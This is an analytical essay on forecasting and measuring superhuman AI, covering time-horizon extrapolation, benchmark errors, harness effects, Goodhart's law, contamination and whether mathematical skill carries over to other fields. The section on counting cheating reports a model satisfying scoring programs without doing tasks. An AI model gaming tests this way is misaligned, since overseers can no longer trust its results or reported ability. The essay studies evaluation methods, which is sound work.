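To turn the trend into a date for a superhuman coder, a forecaster needs the current horizon, its doubling time and the horizon a superhuman coder would require. The number of doublings remaining is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to the current one.

Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was 10 years. They also considered "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows the dates these numbers imply, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

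| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if doublings take equal time | Date if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | Endless | Never | December 2028 |

If every doubling takes the same time, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic shifts the predicted date by more than two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the difference is eight months, and even an infinite horizon would be reached in December 2028, because the doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.645 months and so on) never add up to more than 45 months.

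Their full forecast added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than the ones they release. It also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way. In April 2025, this method gave both men medians in 2027. By May, Lifland had moved his median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052.

The December 2025 model moved the date again. With median settings and superexponential growth in both cases, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to overestimating how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. The old model had left out the increasing difficulty of finding software improvements. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the limited supply of computing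 power for experiments and revised estimates of the trend account for about a year each. Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model, with comparatively little due to new observations of AI.

### How long a horizon is enough?

Nobody can measure the horizon that a superhuman coder would need until such a system exists. Lifland's original 80% interval for it ran from one month to 1,200 years. He and Jurkovic thought six months would be about right on real work, timed with the best people and strong incentives. They required a much longer horizon on METR's tasks because those tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

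Lifland's requirement for the Automated Coder is 125 years, although he had set ten years for a harder milestone. Kokotajlo has cut his own requirement from three years to one. At a doubling every four months, Kokotajlo's revision brings the date forward by about six months, while using Lifland's 125 years instead of Jurkovic's 1.5 months delays the date by more than three years.

A reader who commented on the model at AI Futures Project thought its requirements were far too high. An engineer might spend a quarter of a 40-year career, or ten years, writing software. The reader argued that an AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already exceed what one person can achieve in a lifetime, and suspected that month-long tasks might be enough. A co-author replied that it was reasonable to assume steady exponential growth and a lower requirement, and that users could set the model that way.

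No individual could do 125 years of work, but an Automated Coder has to replace a whole staff, and a hundred engineers can do that much in fifteen months. It's still unclear why a system would need to do all of it as one task, when the engineers divide it up.

### Does the horizon grow faster than exponentially?

The shape of the curve matters even more than the requirement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the shape alone can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

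Lifland now gives superexponential growth a 90% probability, up from 45% in the original forecast. He gave two reasons in the AXRP interview. The first is that there will eventually be an AI that beats the best people at tasks of any length, and its horizon would seem infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. He also thinks that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many new skills, while an AI that can manage a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills it needs for a 500-year one, such as planning and noticing its own mistakes.

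Jacob Hilton disputes this in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, where he argues that forecasters should put no more than about 5% on a superexponential fit to current measurements. He doesn't rule out such growth later, once AI speeds up AI research.

He thinks the recent acceleration happened because companies began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning, and could increase its computing budget very fast because it started so small. The budget can't keep growing that fast once reinforcement learning takes up much of the total. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Kokotajlo leans towards the same explanation, partly because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time.

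Hilton argues on theoretical grounds that a model trained on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, horizons should too.

He also rejects the idea of an infinite horizon because it assumes perfect reliability. If an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks and its failures are independent, it would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time. A real ten-million-year task would be harder still, because the ten parts would also have to be fitted together. Success therefore keeps falling as tasks get longer, and the horizon stays finite.

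One of the AI 2027 timelines forecasters replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He said that past measurements hardly distinguish the two curves and that he relied on the conceptual argument. He found it very hard to believe that going from one million years to ten million would take as much progress as going from one hour to ten. He accepted that the reliability argument was the main reason to doubt an infinite horizon, but he thought it "pretty crazy" that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail once a task was long enough.

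The data can't yet show whether the time horizon's doubling time is constant or shrinking. By February 2026, eleven months after Lifland and Jurkovic's starting point, constant doubling times implied an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes, and shrinking ones implied about 95 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, on a revised set of tasks and with a large margin of error. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several growth curves to the full record and finds that they are nearly the same over past data but give very different forecasts.

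Hilton's argument that horizons stay finite seems sound, but it doesn't rule out their growing at an accelerating rate for a long time and becoming very large. Lifland's intuition about skills could still be right over the range that matters for replacing engineers. As he admitted to Filan, forecasts will depend on intuitions like this until people agree on a better trend to extrapolate.

Mathematics may provide better evidence. Hilton later discussed an observation by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that the problems AI could solve in successive years would have taken a good mathematician roughly five seconds, then one minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes. If the time kept growing tenfold each year, the next problems would have taken about 15 hours, and Brown didn't expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem until perhaps 2028. When AI reached that point much sooner, Hilton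 wrote that a careful study confirming the jump would be substantial evidence against his argument. Such a study would have to account for computing costs and for the problems that AI failed to solve.

### From test tasks to released software

An AI with a long horizon on METR's tasks would still lack some of what an engineer's job requires. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to estimate the size of this gap with a second method. They started from the point at which AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of realistic, automatically scored AI research tasks. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each item would take. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same.

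| What the AI would still have to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reaching the required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
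| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The professional forecasters allowed less time than the other two for longer tasks, which a time horizon measures, and more for everything else. The three disagree most about working from a vague description without tests. ICPC problems don't measure that ability, because each comes with an exact description and a judge that tests every answer.

There is some evidence that this ability lags behind. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. A colleague may refuse to add code to a project even if it passes every test.

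A third way to measure progress is to count the software people produce with AI's help. In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise in proportion.

At the top of that range, each release involved slightly more than twice as much coding activity as before. One explanation is that writing code is only part of making software. If coding accounted for a little over a third of the work, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, output would rise by about 30%. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and checking whether it does what customers need.

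But that calculation equates more activity with faster work, and the two may differ. AI may lead people to write longer code for the same result. It may also lead them to put more into each release, in which case the 30% would understate the gain.

The study also describes people working with AI, so it can't show how close AI is to replacing them. But it gives a reason to distrust thresholds based on the amount of code AI writes. A company could have AI write nearly all its code and still release only a little more software than before, because its engineers spend their time checking the AI's code.

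## Why can careful measurements disagree about whether a threshold has been passed?

Two teams can test the same AI system carefully and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is superhuman. They may compare it with different people, give it different tools or count doubtful answers differently. Sometimes the test itself contains unnoticed mistakes.

### Which people set the human baseline?

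In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and specialists with graduate training, worked in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The teams could use the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders for help.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, the leading AI system on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%, or five problems. The AI narrowly beat the average team but scored below the teams' combined result of 35%, which counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams solved it. Every problem the AI solved was also solved by at least one team.

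Neither human score is quite fair. The competition covered four advanced fields and no team had specialists in all of them, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Under the pooled score, people had up to eight attempts at each problem and the AI had only one. Epoch thought a fair human score was probably between 20% and 30%, which is too close to the AI's score to tell which did better.

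Epoch also tried to estimate how people would do on the full benchmark. About 70% of the competition problems came from the hardest of three tiers, compared with 40% of the full set, so Epoch gave the easier problems more weight. The same adjustment would give o4-mini-medium an estimated score of 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%. Epoch therefore doubted the adjustment and suspected that the easier problems in the competition were unusually easy for their tier.

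| Comparison | People | o4-mini-medium | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team, competition problems | 19% | 22% | AI |
| Any team, competition problems | 35% | 22% | People |
| Average team, adjusted for difficulty | 30% | 37% | AI |
| Any team, adjusted for difficulty | 52% | 37% | People |
| Average team, adjusted, against the AI's real score on the full benchmark | 30% | 19% | People |

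The time limit matters too. The AI took between five and 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thought people might do substantially better with more time. Even a clear win over these teams wouldn't have shown that the AI was better than the best mathematicians, since many of the participants were undergraduates.

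The best AI systems now score far above all of these baselines, but the date they passed the threshold depends on which baseline is used. Someone using 19% could have declared the threshold passed in 2025. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported a best score of 50% in 2026, which was still below a threshold of 52%.

In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues criticised claims that language models had become superhuman at understanding language, because the benchmarks behind those claims didn't compare people and models fairly.

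### Benchmarks with wrong answers

The MIT competition used the original version of FrontierMath, which turned out to contain many errors. Reviewers who rechecked a random sample for Epoch AI initially found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which people then checked, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

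If each of those errors made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the original benchmark. Passing a threshold of 60% would have required giving some of the same wrong answers. The errors may also have affected the human baseline. If the 23 competition problems were as error-prone as the rest, about ten of them were faulty, and both the teams and the AI may have found correct answers that earned no credit.

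Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models ranked in much the same order on the corrected version of the benchmark, but all scored higher. So the original was still fairly good for deciding which model was best, but much worse for deciding whether any model had reached a fixed level.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post that relies partly on secondary leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the corrections and 72.5% after them. The post attributes most of the rise to the corrections. They plausibly explain most of it, but not quite all. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 gained a mark on all 12 corrected problems and had failed all seven removed ones, its score would have risen only to about 70%. Luck or different settings could account for the rest.

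Programming benchmarks have similar faults. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems and uses automatic tests to check an AI's solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

A perfect engineer might therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. If a test rejects most correct solutions, a model that passes it may have remembered the solution the test was written for, so a very high score on this benchmark could reflect memory as much as skill.

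### The same model with different software

A score also depends on the harness. On each FrontierMath problem, Epoch AI lets a model write and run short programs, and stops it after a million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). A model that has used 660,000 tokens has to submit an answer in its next message. These limits are sensible, but another tester could reasonably choose others.

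In 2025, OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for its model o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Giving the same model more computing power and better tools can produce a gap like this. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online discussion from that year, includes a complaint about how hard it was to find out how well any model did.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the day OpenAI began releasing it in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

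The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models, which makes sense because they were all tested under the same conditions. For a threshold about what AI can do at all, 99.9% seems more relevant. A mathematician who needs a notebook to solve a problem can still solve it. But software designed around a particular kind of puzzle can also supply part of the solution, in which case the score partly reflects the engineers' work.

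### How should testers count cheating?

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ because of how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated, for example by finding a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if the tester excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon if cheating counts as failure, and within it otherwise.

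Counting cheating as failure seems best for anyone who wants to know what work the model would deliver. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Throwing out the attempts may overstate its ability if the model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it. Only the lowest of the three estimates is below 16 hours, the most that METR can measure reliably.

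Human graders face the same choice on a smaller scale. According to Scientific American, some proofs in First Proof's June round had flaws on the borderline between minor and serious. Equally careful graders could therefore have reached slightly different totals.

### How a score can rise without the ability

Cheating on a test is an example of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A school judged by its exam results may teach exam technique at the expense of the subject, so its results improve more than its pupils' knowledge.

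Similarly, training an AI to get a high score strengthens anything that raises the score, including tricks that work only on that kind of test. Developers can unintentionally have the same effect by trying twenty versions of a model and keeping the one with the best benchmark result. That version's score will tend to reflect luck or skill with the benchmark's particular format, as well as skill at mathematics.

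Contamination is a more direct problem, which happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems without having seen the answers, and its training data contained the answers to 20 of the others. It could score 80% on that benchmark, but it would score only about 60% on 100 new problems of the same kind.

However, new problems won't necessarily expose the effects of Goodhart's law. A model that has practised on thousands of similar exercises may do just as well on new ones in the same format and still be poor at anything else. Testers have to change the kind of task to find this out, for example from problems with numerical answers to proofs.

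Both problems are worse for famous benchmarks, because companies have more reason to aim at them and people post more of the answers online. Forecasters like famous benchmarks because many people follow the results, so a forecast can depend on a score that companies have the most reason to push up.

### When people can no longer write the test

Most benchmarks depend on people who can write a hard question, know the answer and mark whatever the AI produces. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, argue that better AI will make this increasingly difficult. They define a "post-comprehension regime" as a situation in which ordinary benchmarks can't detect further progress in the best models, because at least one of these conditions holds:

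- People can't reliably write questions at the limit of the models' ability.
- People can't confirm the correct answers, even when a model proposes them.
- People can't judge a complete solution.
- People can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous or badly posed one.

The FrontierMath audit gives this argument some support. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, other experts reviewed them, and a large share of the errors were found only when AI helped with the review. But people could still decide which of the alleged errors were real.

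Marro and colleagues base their remedy, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, on the same difference. People may not have time to check a 50-page proof, but they may need only ten minutes to check a claim that one step on page 31 is wrong. The method uses people only for these narrower checks.

One model writes a question and an answer. A second model can object that the question is ambiguous or the answer is wrong, and if the objection holds up, the question is dropped. Otherwise the second model answers the question, and the questioner either accepts the answer or points to a specific error. The two can argue for up to five turns each. A panel of other models votes on whether the error is real, and if the panel isn't unanimous, human judges decide. An answer counts as correct if nobody has established an error in it.

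The results then go into a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. The probability that a system succeeds is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − θ)),

where β is the system's ability and θ is the difficulty of the question. If they are equal, the system has a 50% chance. If β is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Here, the difficulty comes entirely from which systems failed, so nobody has to judge it in advance.

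Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics, which gave them 352 questions and 1,897 usable results. Human judges had to settle only 61 disputes. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 (1 would mean the same order).

They also wanted to know whether people could judge models much cleverer than themselves. No such models were available, so they used weak models in place of the people. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst of the eight at answering questions, agreed with the human judges on 93% of the disputes. This is encouraging, but the automatic panels upheld 566 alleged errors and rejected only ten, so a judge who accepted every alleged error might have done nearly as well.

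The experiment's conditions also fell well short of those it was meant for. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions that were hardest for the other leading models, but those models still succeeded on 84% to 93% of them.

A wrong answer can also survive criticism because every model misses the same error. In 1,201 cases, the questioner accepted the other model's answer, and the method counted all of these answers as correct. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that future critics may refute an answer that survives now.

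The ranking's biggest limitation for a superintelligence threshold is that it contains only AI systems, so a model could be far ahead of the others without anyone knowing how it compares with a mathematician. Mathematicians could answer the same questions and get their own β, but researchers would again have to choose which mathematicians to use and how long to give them.

### A test without human answers

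In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues propose a test of superintelligence that doesn't refer to people. It relies on the idea that understanding a pattern means being able to describe it briefly. The 1,000-digit sequence 010101... has a short description, "write 01 five hundred times", and anyone who has found it can also predict what comes next. A random sequence usually has no description much shorter than itself.

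A sequence's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can calculate this for every sequence, so the test uses approximations. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this is an advantage because the test can always get harder, so it can't run out as a fixed set of questions does.

They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct responses into real formulas, lists of the positions where a 1 occurs, and plain copies of the sequence. The score is

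φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of real formulas, position lists and copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well responses of that type compress the sequences. A model that copied out every sequence could score at most 0.01.

| System | Real formulas | Position lists | Copies | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
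| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models can get worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while their scores on human-centred tests improve. But in their tests GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, beat GPT-5.2 just by copying. GPT-5.2 could presumably have copied a short sequence too, so its score of zero probably means that it tried to find real formulas and failed. Marro and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 Pro, a stronger version, had solved 31.3% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 by December 2025, so it is hard to believe that GPT-4o mini was closer to superintelligence.

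The perfect score at the top of the table is also less informative than it looks. It belongs to the researchers' own method, which combines pattern matching with the results of running a very large number of small programs. The scoring uses the same method to estimate complexity, and the researchers say their method gets full marks by design.

The test seems to deal with one kind of contamination. When Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added sequences of ordinary whole numbers, the language models did much better. The researchers suspect the models had memorised formulas for familiar sequences, and they recommend using only binary ones. This is a reasonable precaution, although whole numbers may also make some patterns easier to detect.

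Unlike a human baseline, a superintelligence threshold based on SuperARC doesn't depend on which people took part. But the system with a perfect score can't hold a conversation or design a machine, so it is nothing like what Good or Bostrom described. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at the test and have no common sense or social intelligence, and they don't necessarily expect people to do well on it either. A high score would be evidence of one ability that a superintelligence might need, but the test doesn't show how that ability relates to the others.

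### What can a proof checker settle?

Formal proof avoids some of these problems while staying relevant to questions people care about. A checker such as Lean can verify a proof even if nobody knew the answer in advance or can follow the whole solution. Mathematicians can also state many problems they can't solve, so they are unlikely to run out soon. When Skuse wrote, 692 of the Erdős problems were open.

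Marro and colleagues argue that if an AI writes a formal proof too long for people to read, people will have to trust the AI they are trying to test. This seems mistaken about the proof itself, because a separate program, the proof checker, checks every step. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, but those are usually much shorter than the proof.

Testers also have to state the problem correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone translates this into Lean and forgets to require positive numbers, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could disprove it at once, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof. Everyone would notice the mistake in a theorem this famous, but with an obscure open problem, testers might mistake the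 result of a translation error for a breakthrough.

Requiring formal proofs can also make an AI look less capable than it is. Epoch's set of Erdős problems requires them and has a default budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* lists the extra burden of formalising a result as one of the benchmark's limitations. An AI might find a correct argument but use up the budget before it had finished writing the proof in Lean. It would get no credit, although a mathematician could publish the same argument in ordinary prose.

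Many tasks also have no formal statement to check. A computer can verify that a program meets a specification, but not that the specification describes what the customer wanted. A proof checker doesn't help us judge how hard a theorem was to prove.

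## Does superhuman theorem proving imply superhuman ability in other fields?

People who are exceptionally good at mathematics tend to do well on other mental tests too, so it is natural to expect the same of a machine. Psychologists call the common factor behind such scores *g*, or general intelligence. If machines also vary in *g*, one that was far better than every mathematician at proving theorems would probably be far better than people at most other things. But if *g* only describes how abilities correlate in humans, we may not be able to infer much about a machine's other abilities from superhuman theorem proving.

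### Is there one quantity to measure?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker debated this in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he thought almost anyone would accept one example, an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting from 1904, Einstein took about one year to reach special relativity and about 11 to reach general relativity. The AI would need about nine hours for the first and four days for the second.

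In principle, such an AI could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, so anyone who thinks the brain is a kind of computer should accept that it is possible. Aaronson therefore sees superintelligence as a question of engineering, though he didn't claim to know when, if ever, anyone would achieve it.

Pinker replied that intelligence is a set of mechanisms, each suited to particular goals and surroundings, rather than something that Einstein had a lot of. "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein," he wrote. In the early 1950s Einstein thought that only a world government could stop humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker doubted that a machine would be superintelligent just because it could give such advice in seconds. He expected "better and better gadgets" rather than one machine that was better at everything.

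He also doubted that speed would help much, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each theory were a string of binary digits, a search that ran a thousand times faster could cover strings only about ten digits longer in the same time. Aaronson answered that this changes the example, because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone speeds him up.

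Pinker's other objection, that scientists need experiments, is harder to answer. Faster thinking doesn't make a particle accelerator or a clinical trial run a thousand times faster. Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so a very fast thinker could become superhuman at mathematics well before it was superhuman at physics or medicine.

In *Einstein-Years*, the physicist Matt von Hippel questions whether more thinking time would have helped even Einstein, who spent decades on a unified theory of physics and, as far as von Hippel knows, made no useful progress. He thinks this happened because Einstein's background, temperament and interests suited him to certain problems and physics eventually needed something else, not because Einstein got older. A simulation that started in 1904 and repeated Einstein's career would reach the year of his death in under three weeks, and it would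 have spent much of that time on the unified theory.

Von Hippel concedes that simulating a population of scientists, with new geniuses appearing over time, would make Aaronson's argument work. A century of physicists did produce the Standard Model, the accepted theory of fundamental particles. But a population with different talents seems closer to Pinker's set of mechanisms than to a single quantity.

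Pinker discussed *g* in a second exchange, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, after the writer Sarah Constantin noted that he had defended using it to compare people. He likened it to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but that doesn't explain how engines work. He also wrote that if very high scores on the parts of an IQ test were enough for superintelligence, it would have existed since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

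Pinker thinks people's scores on tests of different abilities go together because they partly reflect how well the whole brain works. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in a theorem prover, so its skill at mathematics is not a good basis for inferring its other abilities.

He then compared superintelligence with Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but which no single kind of body could provide. Aaronson replied that the human brain is unlikely to be near the physical limit, because the size of the birth canal and the supply of energy constrained it and evolution did not select it for number theory. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic hearing about a single device that plays music, stores books, sends messages and does difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that each function was very hard to achieve, but wrong to think that no one device could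 perform them all.

The computer is Aaronson's best example because it shows that one mechanism can support very different abilities. But a computer that could calculate couldn't play music until someone wrote a program to do that. So Aaronson seems right that superintelligence is possible, but great skill in one field seems to be weak evidence of it, as Pinker argues.

### Why mathematics could run ahead

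Training methods give a more practical reason to expect uneven abilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. The program can find a correct attempt even if only one in a thousand succeeds, whereas paying a mathematician to check them all would be too expensive. In fields where a program can check the answers, the amount of feedback therefore depends mostly on computing power and the supply of problems.

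Running a small company is very different from proving theorems. The results of a decision may take a year to appear and depend partly on luck, and no one can rerun the year a thousand times to see which decisions worked.

Human experts also perform better in some fields than in others. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts perform well with those in which they perform badly. Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters were in the first group, and stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists were in the second. The first group did better partly because they tended to get quick, clear feedback on repeated tasks.

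Hilton turned this argument into a forecast in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought AI that could do ten years of a mathematician's work in a couple of hours was a serious possibility within four to eight years. For several years after that, AI might still be worse than people at most office jobs, and the world economy might grow by less than 10% a year. He set aside the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, as well as any catastrophe or coordinated slowdown.

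AI can't become superhuman just by learning from a fixed collection of human work. Hilton thought it would probably become superhuman, given enough computing power, if it could also generate varied problems that gradually got harder and translate reliably between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proof. He thought both could be achieved with methods not far beyond those of the time.

He expected other work to lag because companies would have to collect slow, expensive feedback from real projects. Collecting it could easily take two to five years or more. He also checked this against revenue. AI companies were earning about 0.01% of world output, and OpenAI projected tenfold growth over four years. Another tenfold increase over the next four years would bring the share to about 1% in 2033. This is a crude measure because companies capture only part of the value they create.

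Under this forecast, mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics would change radically. Most experimental sciences would gain much less because a lack of theorems isn't what limits their progress.

One commenter on Hilton's post thought AI might instead learn to check ordinary written proofs reliably, as mathematicians do. If the same method worked for software and other tasks that are fairly easy to check, progress in mathematics would bring progress in those fields. Hilton agreed that formal proof probably hadn't driven the Olympiad results. But he guessed that known answers had still been important in training, and there are no known answers to problems that humans can't solve.

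Another commenter argued that a superhuman mathematician would be a superhuman programmer almost by definition. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proof is a program and the theorem describes what the program does. For example, a suitable proof that every list of numbers can be sorted contains a method for sorting a list. But such a program could be very slow, and someone still has to write an exact description of what it should do.

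The mathematical half of Hilton's forecast seems on course so far. AI systems moved from Olympiad problems to short research problems within about a year, though no system that outsiders have tested meets his threshold. The argument explains why mathematics could get ahead of other fields, but the size of the lead depends on how much a model learns from mathematics that it can use elsewhere.

### Does training on mathematics carry over?

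Researchers have tested this by training small language models on mathematics alone and then giving them other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both used Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and about 5,000 mathematics problems. The table gives scores before and after reinforcement learning. The last column, where filled in, gives the model's score after training on the relevant kind of task instead of mathematics.

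| Researchers | Test | Before | After training on mathematics | After training on the relevant task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | |
| Huan and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | |
| Huan and colleagues | Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | |
| Yin and colleagues | Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | |
| Yin and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | |
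| Yin and colleagues | Open-ended conversation | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 10.7% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | Logic problems | 21.3% | 30.3% | 97.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | Mixed puzzles | 2.1% | 5.9% | 29.0% |

Coding clearly benefits, but the other results are mixed, and some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model scored less than that even after the mathematics training. Before the training, it probably often failed to give a usable answer, so part of the nine-point gain may come from learning to give one.

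Huan and colleagues also calculated a "transferability index", which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report an index of about 80% for other reasoning tasks. Nearly all of this comes from one planning benchmark, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that benchmark, the index calculated from their figures is about 15%.

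The training method matters a great deal. When Huan and colleagues trained the model to imitate another model's written solutions, its mathematics improved, but its instruction-following score fell from 69% to about 42%. The order of training can matter too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell by 13 percentage points.

Mathematics may not be special as a training subject. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on ordinary conversations, using a second model to score the quality of its replies. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, compared with 79.8% after mathematics training. Most of the gains in mathematics and coding appeared with only 1,000 training prompts.

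A likely explanation is that the models learned to work through problems at greater length. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined an existing model trained on just 817 mathematics problems with long solutions that included checks of their steps. The training improved its score by about 10% on GPQA and 12% on a logic test, in relative terms, and it also wrote longer answers in other subjects. Training on short solutions often made models worse outside mathematics. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit comes early, and a model that already reasons at length has less to gain from learning to prove more theorems.

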